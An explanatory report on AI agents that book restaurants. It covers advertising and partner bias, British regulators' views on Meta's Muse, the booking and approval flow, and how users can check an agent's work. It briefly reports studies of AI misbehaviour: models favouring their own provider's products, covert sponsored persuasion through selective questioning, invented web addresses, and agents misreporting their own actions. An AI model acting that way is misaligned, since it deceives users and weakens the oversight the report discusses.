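Partner connections like Muse's give some businesses an advantage even if nobody pays for a higher rank. If a restaurant agent gets complete, current data from one booking platform and patchy data from everywhere else, restaurants on that platform will have full rows while others have cells marked "unknown". An agent that drops incomplete rows will mostly recommend restaurants on that platform. Paid data has a similar effect, since an agent without a licence for Yelp's reviews has less information about restaurants that are reviewed mainly there.

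The agent can counter this by trying another channel to fill each important gap before it ranks the rows. It can also rank each incomplete row twice, once with a good value in the empty cell and once with a bad one. If a restaurant would rank first with the good value, it is worth calling to get the actual one.

Advertising creates a more direct conflict. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft both say that sponsored content should stay separate from a chatbot's ordinary answers and should not influence them. Meta has said that Muse doesn't share conversations with advertisers, but this privacy promise doesn't rule out giving a partner or advertiser a better place on the shortlist.

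Labelling the advertisements may not be enough. *Monetizing Intelligence* notes that users can fail to recognise a sponsored recommendation in a chatbot's answer even when the company discloses it. In the United States, Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven large AI companies about their safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors. The paper's economic model suggests that if advertising is limited, users see fewer advertisements, but the company also earns less from improving a service that advertising funds.

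There is some evidence that a chatbot can sell more effectively than a page of search results. In the two experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 participants chose an eBook from a real catalogue, some of them with an AI shopping assistant, and the researchers randomly selected which books were sponsored. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), people chose sponsored books substantially more often when the assistant actively promoted them than when the books were only placed prominently in search results. But when participants could keep the book or take $1 instead, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the experiments don't establish that people ended up with books they valued less.

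A provider could also influence the choice through the questions its agent asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* examines this possibility with simulated shoppers. Suppose restaurant A pays for promotion and restaurant B is quieter. If the agent asks how much the food matters and never mentions noise, the user will probably give answers that favour A, even though every fact in the comparison is correct.

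Asking for a table seems to be a good defence against sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated an earlier study of them with twelve models, then added a user request of about 30 tokens for a table. This removed the effect of sponsorship in every model. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that needs regulation, because users can't be expected to protect themselves through careful wording. Users also can't tell from a table whether the provider has left out an option.

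Models can be biased towards their own provider's products even when nobody has bought an advertisement. The newsletter Latent Space asked leading models for recommendations in 161 product categories. For coding agents, Anthropic's models tended to recommend Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's recommended its Codex, and Meta's Muse recommended Muse Code, although some GPT models recommended Claude. It isn't clear from these results whether the companies intended this or the models learned it from their training text. In 28 of the categories, all the models agreed on one dominant choice, so an agent from a second company won't always give a different recommendation.

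In Britain, the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* examines how agents could affect consumers and how existing law applies to agents, and comes with guidance for businesses on complying with the law. On 30 October 2026, the CMA and the regulators for financial services, data protection and communications published a joint statement on how their existing rules cover personal agents. The CMA also spoke to Meta before Muse's British launch, and says this led to changes intended to make the app's terms fairer. Even with fairer terms, users can't see why one restaurant ranked above another unless the provider discloses which businesses pay it or supply it with data, and the agent marks those businesses in the comparison table.

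## Making the booking and answering for mistakes

Before the booking, an agent's mistake costs the user little more than time. A booking takes a table away from other diners and may commit the user to a deposit, so the agent should go through these steps in order:

1. Check again that the restaurant has a table for six on Saturday at 19:30.
2. Confirm how long the group can stay, how the kitchen handles nuts, and who keeps the deposit if the user cancels.
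3. Show the user these details and ask for approval.
4. Send the booking once.
5. Save the confirmation and compare it with the user's original request.
6. Cancel any table it was holding in reserve.

Asking about the allergy again lets the restaurant correct a waiter's guess and note the allergy on the booking.

A required deposit can stop the agent from booking an available table, so the user may have to pay it themselves. ChatGPT has no payment step, and a bank or payment company may refuse payments from other agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in Britain, has asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent at all.

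### When the table goes first

While the agent waits for approval, someone else can book the table. If a tenth of the free tables go each hour, as in the earlier example, the user's first choice has a 73% chance of still being free after three hours and a 28% chance after 12. An agent that asks at ten in the evening and gets an answer at ten the next morning will usually have lost the table.

It helps if the user approves an order of preference, such as restaurant A, then B, then C. If the three restaurants fill up independently, at least one still has a table 98% of the time after three hours and 63% after 12.

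If the restaurant allows free cancellation, the agent could also book first and ask the user afterwards. That secures the table, but the restaurant can't offer it to anyone else while the user decides.

### Double bookings and wrong numbers

If the page freezes after an agent sends a booking, the agent can't tell whether the restaurant received it. Suppose this happens in 2% of bookings, and the restaurant has received half of those. An agent that always tries again will book twice for 1% of users. One that never tries again will leave 1% of users without a table and another 1% with a table they don't know about.

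To avoid a duplicate booking, the agent should look for the reservation in the user's account or inbox, or call the restaurant, before it tries again. Booking platforms can help by accepting a unique reference with each request. If the same reference arrives twice, the platform creates only one reservation. Payment companies use this method to avoid charging a card twice. Two sub-agents could also book separately for the same user, so only the lead agent should be able to book.

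There seem to be no published cases of a restaurant agent booking twice after a frozen page, but restaurant owners have reported wrong party sizes. Ynet describes complaints from New York about automated bookings, including a table booked for five when only two people came. It doesn't say whether the software got the number wrong or three guests canceled.

For the dinner, too low a guest count would be worse. If the booking form defaults to two guests and the agent doesn't change it, six people will arrive at a table for two. The confirmation is the agent's last easy chance to catch the error. The agent has to compare it with the user's request rather than its own notes, which may contain the same mistake.

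### Tables that nobody uses

An agent could hold a table at all three suitable restaurants while the user decides. Unless it cancels in time, two of those restaurants will turn other diners away for a group that never comes. Restaurant workers estimated that an empty table for two costs about $80 on average, Ynet reports. At the same rate per seat, two empty tables for six would cost $480.

If many people did this, the effect on other diners could be large. The city in the earlier example has room for 6,000 parties on a Saturday. If a tenth of those parties used agents that each held three tables, the agents would hold 1,800 tables for 600 dinners. The other 1,200 tables, a fifth of the city's supply, would look taken although nobody meant to use them. With fewer tables free, agents would have more reason to hold several early.

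Some restaurants cancel the bookings of people who hold many tables. In January 2026, Mawn, a 28-seat Cambodian restaurant in Philadelphia, found a woman offering its reservations for sale in a Facebook group and cancelled all 11 of hers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Reservation scalpers are headed for Philly. Can restaurants clap back?* (2026). She may not have used any software, but an agent that held several tables at one restaurant under a single name, say at different times on the same evening, might look like a reseller to the owner.

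Restaurants can't easily tell bots from real customers. In Estadão's *Proprietários de restaurantes estão fartos dos bots que fazem reservas*, a manager of the New York bar Double Chicken Please says the signs of a bot include jumbled email addresses and a run of bookings at 19:00 every Friday and Saturday. But the bar was often unsure and didn't want to cancel on a real customer. When a bot's credit card was invalid, the bar lost its $20 cancellation fee as well as the customers it could have seated.

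People missed restaurant reservations long before they had agents. About 28% of Americans admitted missing at least one in the past year without cancelling it, according to OpenTable research cited by Ynet. Agents could reduce no-shows by reminding users and cancelling for them, or increase them by making it effortless to book a table on a whim. Kimberley Coke, who gets tables for celebrities, fears an increase. Infostart reports her as saying that customers who book through apps may not appear, and that nothing is worse for a restaurant in December than empty tables.

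ChatGPT can't cancel reservations, and Komando warns that users who expect it to could get a strike on their booking account or have to pay a fee. An agent that can't cancel should at least send the user the cancellation deadline and a link to the reservation.

These cases don't show how often agents' bookings go wrong. Nobody appears to have published industry-wide figures that separate agents' bookings from those people make themselves.

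### When many agents want the same table

Agents that use the same model and the same reviews may all put the same restaurant first. Its tables then go to the fastest agents, which encourages developers to build agents that check for tables several times a second. Sources at the booking platform Resy said it was having to block many accounts that bots were using to book tables at 4 Charles Prime Rib, according to The Insider.

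Agents could reduce the competition by choosing at random between restaurants that score almost the same. Suppose ten agents each want one table, and ten equally good restaurants have one table left each. If all ten agents try the same restaurant, only one gets a table. If each picks at random, on average between six and seven get one at the first attempt. The user loses very little, since a tiny difference in scores is probably noise. The agent should still tell the user that it chose between near-equals, in case they have a reason to prefer one.

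### Where products ask for approval

| Product | Who completes the booking | Where the user approves it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mode | The user | On the booking partner's page |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | In the chat, by picking a table |
| Muse | Muse, or the user on a partner's service | Before a purchase or an email; unclear for a free table |

Clemence explains that AI Mode leaves the last step of the booking to the user. The user therefore sees the date and party size again on the partner's own form, but someone else may take the table in the meantime.

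ChatGPT users normally pick a table before the booking goes through. But the sample prompt in Komando is to show the open times and "then book the best one". Someone who copies it has approved a booking before seeing which restaurant they will get.

The Paypers reports that Muse's approval rule covers purchases and emails. LBC's *Meta Muse AI system launches in UK* says Muse can also make bookings, but doesn't mention approval for them. Punto Informatico's *Meta Muse arriva nel Regno Unito, ma le autorità vigilano* says the rule covers "critical" actions and gives the same two examples. An ordinary reservation costs nothing and may not involve an email, so it is unclear whether Muse needs approval to make one.

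Most people seem to want the final say. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% trusted it to place an order. In another survey, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake.

A user can also set limits in advance and let the agent act within them. Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026) reports that shortly before Muse's British launch, an agent bought nine mini pizzas from Papa John's in an FCA-supervised test. The agent had a maximum spend per transaction and per month, agreed with Lloyds Bank, and never received the account's security details. For the dinner, a user might allow any of the three restaurants, a start between 19:00 and 20:00, and a deposit of up to £60. The agent would then ask again only if it had to go outside those limits.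 A spending limit caps the loss, but it would not stop the agent from paying a £60 deposit for the wrong Saturday.

### What approval can't catch

A user who sees the wrong day, such as "Sunday", on the approval screen can stop the booking. But if a waiter said "we can't guarantee that it's nut-free" and the agent misheard, the screen may say "safe for nut allergy", and the user can't tell from it that anything is wrong.

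Suppose 10% of proposed bookings contain a mistake, and the mistake is visible on the screen in 60% of those cases. If the user notices 80% of the visible mistakes, requiring the user's approval reduces the share of faulty bookings from 10% to 5.2%. Even a user who notices every visible mistake would still approve a faulty booking 4% of the time.

Users can catch more mistakes if the agent shows its evidence. For example, a user who reads "The chef said on Thursday at 14:10 that nut dishes have their own pans" can notice that nobody asked about the fryer. The agent should put such details on one screen just before the booking, because a user who has to approve 30 small steps will probably stop reading them.

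Media Drum World suggests that tapping "yes" on a wrong order may also make it harder for the user to argue that the mistake wasn't theirs. That seems fair if the screen showed the wrong date, but much less fair if the agent hid a doubt about the allergy.

### When a business uses an agent

A restaurant or comparison website may use an agent to deal with its customers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for such businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, on 9 March 2026. According to the guidance, a business is responsible for its agent's actions as it is for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

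If a restaurant's automated phone line wrongly tells callers that the kitchen has a separate fryer, the restaurant can't escape responsibility by blaming the company that supplied the software.

One example in the guidance is a service whose agent asks customers for their preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers. By that standard, a restaurant service that checked 212 of 300 places should say so. The guidance also advises businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. It covers how businesses treat customers, so it doesn't settle whether a diner's agent must identify itself to a restaurant.

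### When a company supplies an agent to consumers

Meta supplies Muse, which acts for the diner. Media Drum World points out that the March guidance doesn't directly settle what happens when a user's own assistant misreads an instruction.

According to Lewis Silkin's summary of their joint statement of 30 October 2026, the CMA and three other regulators want businesses to think about how consumers give an agent permission, who is responsible if something goes wrong, and how consumers can put it right. The summary contains no fixed rule for dividing the blame between the user, the supplier and the restaurant.

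The CMA (2026) was more specific about suppliers' duties on 24 November, the day Muse launched in Britain. Suppliers must explain an agent's limitations and let users control it easily. The agent must work as the company presents it, and its terms should not surprise users about who is responsible. The CMA didn't list the changes Meta had made to its terms after the two held talks, and said it would keep reviewing how Muse works in practice.

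One change requires Meta to use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, according to WIRED's reporting, cited by Media Drum World. The terms also state that Muse's answers can be inaccurate and that it may not complete an action as intended, so a failed booking alone probably wouldn't breach them. A user would have a stronger complaint if Muse reported a table as confirmed when the restaurant had never replied.

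The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. Its chief executive, Paul Arnold, says in *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme but remains responsible for complying with the law. Malcolm's ICO blog post, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026), gives a restaurant reservation as an example of a low-risk task. Most reservations are low-risk, but this one includes health information about a guest who may never have used the agent. The agent can reduce the risk by telling the restaurant about the allergy without naming the guest. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

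The four regulators also wrote to ministers on 16 November, in a letter published by their joint forum, the DRCF (2026). They complained that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore, 2026). That passage doesn't appear to single out Meta. But the FCA's head of innovation, Colin Payne, said separately that Meta had declined a joint test of Muse and had told the FCA of its plans only the month before the launch. Meta said it had "engaged constructively" with regulators.

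The regulators also expect companies to reassess an agent when they change it. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains that an update can alter the legal position if it lets an agent take a new action or reduces human oversight. An update that let Muse pay deposits without asking the user would do both.

Getting money back may be difficult. In Britain, Section 75 protects credit card purchases costing between £100 and £30,000. The consumer group Which? says it is not yet known whether Section 75 or card companies' chargeback schemes would apply to purchases through an AI platform, Media Drum World reports. Neither would help six people who arrive to find that their free reservation doesn't exist, because there is no payment to refund.

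A user who complains also has to show where the mistake happened. The agent's supplier bears some responsibility if the chef said "shared fryer" and the agent recorded "separate", but the complaint is with the restaurant if the chef wrongly said "separate". Lewis Silkin reports that some respondents to the DRCF's work on consumers and AI called for traceable logs of agents' actions. For the dinner, a useful log would include the call transcript, the screen the user approved and the restaurant's confirmation.

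## How a user can check the agent's answer

A user can call the recommended restaurant and confirm in three minutes that it meets all three hard requirements, which is much less time than an agent needs to find it. Confirming that it is the best of the 300 takes far longer, because the user would have to repeat much of the search. Finding one better restaurant would disprove the claim, but a user who calls a dozen others and finds none better still has 287 left to check.

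Answers can be easier to check than to find, and researchers also use this to test agents. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) sets 130 web-research tasks. Many have answers that nobody can write down in advance because prices and stock change. The researchers know the conditions a correct answer must meet, so their software checks each condition separately. When a task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget, for example, the software checks the budget and then each item.

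### Seven checks and what they miss

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A dated source for every fact | Invented or out-of-date facts | Mistakes in the source itself |
| Call transcripts | Questions the agent never asked, answers it overstated | Words the software misheard |
| A score the user can recompute | Wrong sums, hidden weights | Wrong ratings |
| A reason for each exclusion | Mistakes that removed a suitable restaurant | Restaurants the agent never listed |
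| A list of places not reached | Blocked websites, unanswered calls | Restaurants the agent never listed |
| A second, independent run | One-off mistakes | Mistakes that both runs make |
| A search for a restaurant the user knows | Large gaps in the list | Gaps among less familiar restaurants |

If the agent cites a source, the user can open the page and check the comparison table against it. A dead link doesn't prove that a fact is false. In *Mind2Web 2*, people who examined agents' answers found invented web addresses, including one for an Amazon purchase. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a browser, reached the right page about a fellowship but then gave an address that was wrong by a few words. The program around the model can prevent this kind of copying error by saving the address when it loads the page, so the model doesn't have to retype it.

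Transcripts matter more now that general assistants make phone calls. UA.News' *Meta adds ability for Muse to call companies* reports that Meta has added calling to Muse for paid subscribers. In an example shared by a Meta employee, Muse told a Volvo dealership that it was calling on a user's behalf and keeping a transcript. If an agent calls a restaurant about a user's food allergy, a transcript can show that it never asked about the fryer. But if the software mistakes the waiter's "can't" for "can", the transcript will contain the same mistake, so the user needs a recording of the answer or a second call to check it.

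The user needs the ratings and the weights to recompute a score. If both are in a spreadsheet, the user can also change the weight on food and see whether restaurant B still beats restaurant A. Position bias could have affected the ratings, but it can't affect how they are added up, because the order of the rows doesn't change the sum.

Reading the reasons for all 297 exclusions would take too long, so the user should start with the restaurants that came closest to qualifying. If the agent filtered the dinner list in stages, it removed 240 restaurants because they had no table, then 45 because of the price and 12 because of the allergy. Those 12 came closest, because they had a table at an acceptable price. The agent shouldn't have ruled out a restaurant because "nobody in the kitchen was available", which is only a reason to call again. A suitable restaurant that the agent wrongly recorded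 as full is much harder to spot among the 240.

The list of places the agent did not reach should come from its records, because models are poor at judging how much they have missed. Kim and colleagues call such gaps silent, because nothing in the answer prompts the user to question it.

A second run can find what the first one missed. In *Mind2Web 2*, OpenAI's Deep Research completed an average of 28% of tasks per attempt, and 40% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. The second figure would have been 63% if the attempts had been independent and every task equally hard, so another attempt helps less than the 28% rate suggests. Two runs may also agree because they made the same error. For the second run, an agent from another company with access to different booking platforms is a better choice than the same agent with the same instructions.

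As a last check, the user can think of a restaurant that should qualify, not mention it to the agent, and look for it in the finished table. Suppose a thorough search lists 90% of the restaurants in the area, a poor one lists 50%, and the user considers both equally likely. If the restaurant is there, the chance that the search was thorough rises from 50% to 64%. If it is missing, the chance falls to 17%. Finding the restaurant is therefore only mildly reassuring, especially if it is famous, but its absence is a strong warning. The check also works if the restaurant turns out to be full, because the table should still list it with the correct reason for excluding it.

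### What a random audit can show

A user can also pick facts at random from the comparison table and check them. If a share e of the facts is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen facts are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean audit leaves plausible, one sets this chance to 5% and solves for e:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 facts, this gives 9.5%. If more than 9.5% of the facts were wrong, an audit of 30 would find no errors less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here. A good approximation is to divide 3 by the number of facts checked. The next table assumes that each check takes 20 seconds:

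| Facts checked, all correct | Error rate the audit still allows | Wrong facts that would mean out of 3,000 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 780 | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 285 | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | About 90 | 33 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 30 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Finding no errors in a check of 30 facts is therefore weak evidence that the table is accurate. If the agent gets 2% of its facts wrong, as in the earlier example, the table has 60 errors, but a random sample of 30 facts will contain none of them 55% of the time. If the user finds one error among the 30, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 9.5% to about 15%.

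The audit is better at catching a mistake that affects a whole column. Suppose the agent misread the date and recorded the availability of all 300 tables for the wrong Saturday. One fact in ten is about availability, so a random sample of 30 facts has a 96% chance of including at least one of these errors. The user will notice it if they check availability for the evening they meant, instead of the date in the agent's notes.

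A program should choose the sample, because a user tends to pick restaurants they recognise and an agent might pick facts that are easy to confirm. Even a fair sample tests only what the agent wrote down, so it can't reveal a restaurant that the agent left out.

### Calling the top three

Ten minutes is also enough for the user to call all three restaurants on the shortlist, for three minutes each, and ask about the table, the price and the nuts. Those calls cover all nine facts about hard requirements. A random sample of 30 facts has only about a 9% chance of including any of those nine, so the user would usually spend the ten minutes on facts that don't affect the dinner.

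The shortlist is also where errors do the most harm. In the earlier example with a 2% error rate on each hard requirement, about one match in five was false. Calling each restaurant on the shortlist can catch these false matches before the user books one.

In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), scientists who review papers suggested a similar division of work, in which AI checks the less important citations and they personally check those that a paper's framing depends on.

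The three calls check only shortlisted restaurants, so they can't reveal a suitable one that the agent wrongly removed. With the same 2% error rate, the agent removes at least one of the three suitable restaurants in about one search in six. Losing one usually makes little difference, because the best of three suitable restaurants is on average only 0.28 points better than the best of two on the ten-point scale used earlier. Booking a restaurant that is unsafe for the guest with the allergy could do far more harm.

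The calls also don't show whether a restaurant meets the user's preferences. A waiter can confirm the price, but is unlikely to say that the food is mediocre or the room too loud. To check the food and noise, the user can read the sentences the ratings are based on, or ask whether there is a table away from the bar.

### How often sources support the claims

Links help users only if the linked pages support what the agent wrote. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI search and research systems on 303 questions in August 2025. Some were debate questions, and the rest came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A language model then judged whether each cited page supported the statement next to it.

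Among the research systems, GPT-5's deep research mode did best, with 79% of its citations supporting the statement they were attached to. Gemini's figure was 50% in the paper's table and 40% in its text. The figure for GPT-5's ordinary web search was 31%. The share of relevant statements that none of a system's listed sources supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. The exact figures are uncertain because the judging model agreed only moderately with people on a sample of 100 judgements (a correlation of 0.62).

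Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A user who opens a link and sees a relevant page could easily assume that it supports the claim.

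The researchers then varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. This is the share of claims that the cited pages supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues think the models confuse facts from different pages when they have more material to combine. If so, an agent comparing 300 restaurants should record each fact and its source as soon as it reads the page, before any other restaurant's menu is in its context.

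Part of the decline could come from the scoring. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no citation of their own. A longer passage could therefore be marked as having more unsupported claims, even if the citation was meant for only the last sentence.

Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test of 100 PhD-level tasks in which support ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another, with tasks from Perplexity users, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the first test, so much of the difference is probably due to how researchers match claims to citations.

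A restaurant's price is simpler than most claims in a research report, so an agent that copies it from one menu may do better than these figures suggest. But facts about the dinner can change. *Mind2Web 2* includes 57 tasks with answers that vary over time, such as whether a hotel has a room on a certain date. Most of the agents did worse on these than on the other tasks, and those that couldn't use live websites often gave outdated or invented answers.

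A source can also support a claim that is false, as when a restaurant's out-of-date menu lists an old price. The date beside the source may not show that the menu is out of date, because it is usually the date the agent read the page, not the date the restaurant wrote the menu.

### A second model as checker

The user can have a second language model compare each fact with its source. Suppose the comparison table has 60 errors in 3,000 facts, and the second model catches 80% of the errors but also flags 3% of the correct facts. It would flag 48 wrong facts and about 88 correct ones. If the agent then looked up all 136 again and got them right, 12 errors would remain.

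A real checker's accuracy depends on how narrow its questions are. In *Mind2Web 2*, the checking software breaks each answer into an average of 34 yes-or-no questions and has a model answer them one at a time. The researchers compared 720 of these judgements with those of a person who knew the tasks well, and found 35 disagreements. After reviewing them, they decided that the person was wrong in 27 cases and the software in seven, and that the sources conflicted in the remaining one. That gives the software an accuracy of 99%.

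This is probably close to the best a checker can do. People refined every set of questions by hand, and building the test took more than 1,000 hours. Someone with experience developing the checkers decided whether the person or the software was right in each disagreement, and the review couldn't find mistakes that both had made. The dinner has only three hard requirements, though, so a user could write questions this narrow in a minute or two, such as "Does this transcript state that nut dishes have their own fryer?"

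Checkers do worse on less controlled material. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether they could tell if numbers in papers written by AI research agents were traceable to their sources. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 102 claims, and people judged 91 of them (89%) to be traceable. A stricter program with fixed rules also accepted 52 of these claims, of which 51 were traceable. But requiring both to accept a claim let through only 54% of the traceable claims, compared with 97% for the model alone. The paper recommends applying the fixed rules first, then having the model sort the remaining claims for a person to review.

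An agent could divide the checking of its comparison table in the same way. Ordinary code can confirm that "£45" appears on the menu page, and a model can judge whether "our chefs take allergies seriously" supports an entry of "separate pans and fryer". The user would see only the doubtful cases.

The choice of model for the checker matters too. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two language models judged the same 100 answers about biomedical claims. One model's verdicts rarely matched either student's, while the other's were much closer. A user can't easily tell which kind of checker they have installed unless they test it on facts they have already confirmed.

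Human checkers also make mistakes. The person in *Mind2Web 2* got nearly 4% of the judgements wrong, and *DeepFact* (2026) found that even experts were unreliable at labelling claims in research reports as true or false. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), an automatic checker reached the right verdict on 44 of 45 claims in data-based articles, and the participants did so on 42. The difference is too small to show which was better.

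Twelve of the 22 participants in that study trusted a result more when separate checks agreed. This is sensible when the checks use different evidence. But a second model that reads the agent's transcript of a phone call is relying on the same evidence as the agent, so its agreement can't rule out a misheard word.

### Whether people check at all

Most people who see an AI-written answer don't open its sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above some search results. People clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

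The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but these data can't show that the summaries caused it. A low rate also doesn't prove that people were careless, since many searches are about things that hardly matter. Someone choosing a restaurant for a guest with an allergy has more reason to check.

Even people told to judge an answer's accuracy mostly don't check its references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students did this task using nine chatbots. For every chatbot, they clicked on or hovered over fewer than 25% of the references. They used ChatGPT's references the most, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. They still rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots. The sample is very small, but the result fits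 the browsing data.

People differ widely in how often they check a chatbot's answers, which averages don't show. In an experiment with six questions, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) recorded how often participants consulted sources beyond those the chatbot provided. The two largest groups were the 82 people who did so for every question and the 63 who never did. Checking seems to depend more on a person's habits than on the question, so it isn't safe to assume that a user will catch an agent's mistake.

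People may also not notice when they stop checking, according to a preliminary study with 12 users of AI tools in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 professional software developers, who described spot-checking agents' work and relying on rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything.

Some mistakes happen too quickly for users to see. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a participant who had turned off action previews didn't realise that the agent had put four croissants in the shopping cart. Seven participants couldn't accurately recall what their agents had done. A wrong party size on a booking form would be just as easy to miss, and asking the user to approve the booking would help only if they read the details first.

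### What plans, sources and confidence do to trust

Showing sources makes people trust an answer more, whether or not the sources are any good. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 4,927 Americans read AI-written answers to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. References raised trust by about the same amount when they were valid as when they were broken or invented. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with citations chosen at random, and also found that people who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

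Both experiments measured people's reported trust, so neither shows whether they would have made a worse choice. The results suggest that a comparison table full of links will look reliable to someone who never opens the links.

Showing the model's confidence didn't help people tell good answers from bad ones either. Li and Aral coloured text green where the model was confident and orange where it wasn't. The colouring lowered trust whether the model's confidence was high or low. If people react the same way to answers about restaurants, marking one answer about nuts as "90% sure" and another as "60% sure" may make them doubt both. A specific note, such as "the waiter did not ask the chef", gives the user something to check.

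Plans can mislead people too. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and planning a trip. Depending on their group, people could edit the agent's plan, correct its actions, do both or do neither. Three of the plans had flaws. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% said they trusted each flawed one. Letting people edit plans or correct actions didn't make their trust more accurate overall.

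Involving users helped with some tasks and hurt with others. The agent alone never completed a currency exchange correctly, because its plan combined two transactions in one step. When users edited the plan, the success rate rose to between 10% and 13%. The success rate for planning a trip to Japan rose from 6% to 23% when users could correct the agent's actions. But when users edited a good plan for setting alarms, success fell from 95% to 75%. Across all six tasks, users who could both edit the plan and correct the agent's actions succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 54% for the agent alone.

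The agent in this study ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so its success rates are a poor guide to current products. The findings about trust may apply better, since newer models write even more plausible plans. In the dinner example, a plan to "check availability, price and allergy policy" would look fine even if the agent never asked about the fryer.

A log of the agent's actions is better evidence of what it did than a plan is, but most people find logs hard to use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that a raw log lists events in order without relating them to the user's request. The user complaints it collected include cases of agents misreporting their own actions.

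*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent that displayed its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts at it were wrong, even though participants could follow and correct the agent throughout. In a simpler task, ordering a pizza, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart had only two.

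In a second study, the researchers compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People found the most errors with a display that listed the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task in a reasonable way.

The researchers then built an interface that showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a third study, also with 12 people, participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy, but it gives no reason to think that a better interface is enough to make users' judgements accurate.

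For the dinner, the agent could also put the restaurant's phone number and the question about the fryer next to the recommendation, so the user can ask the kitchen.
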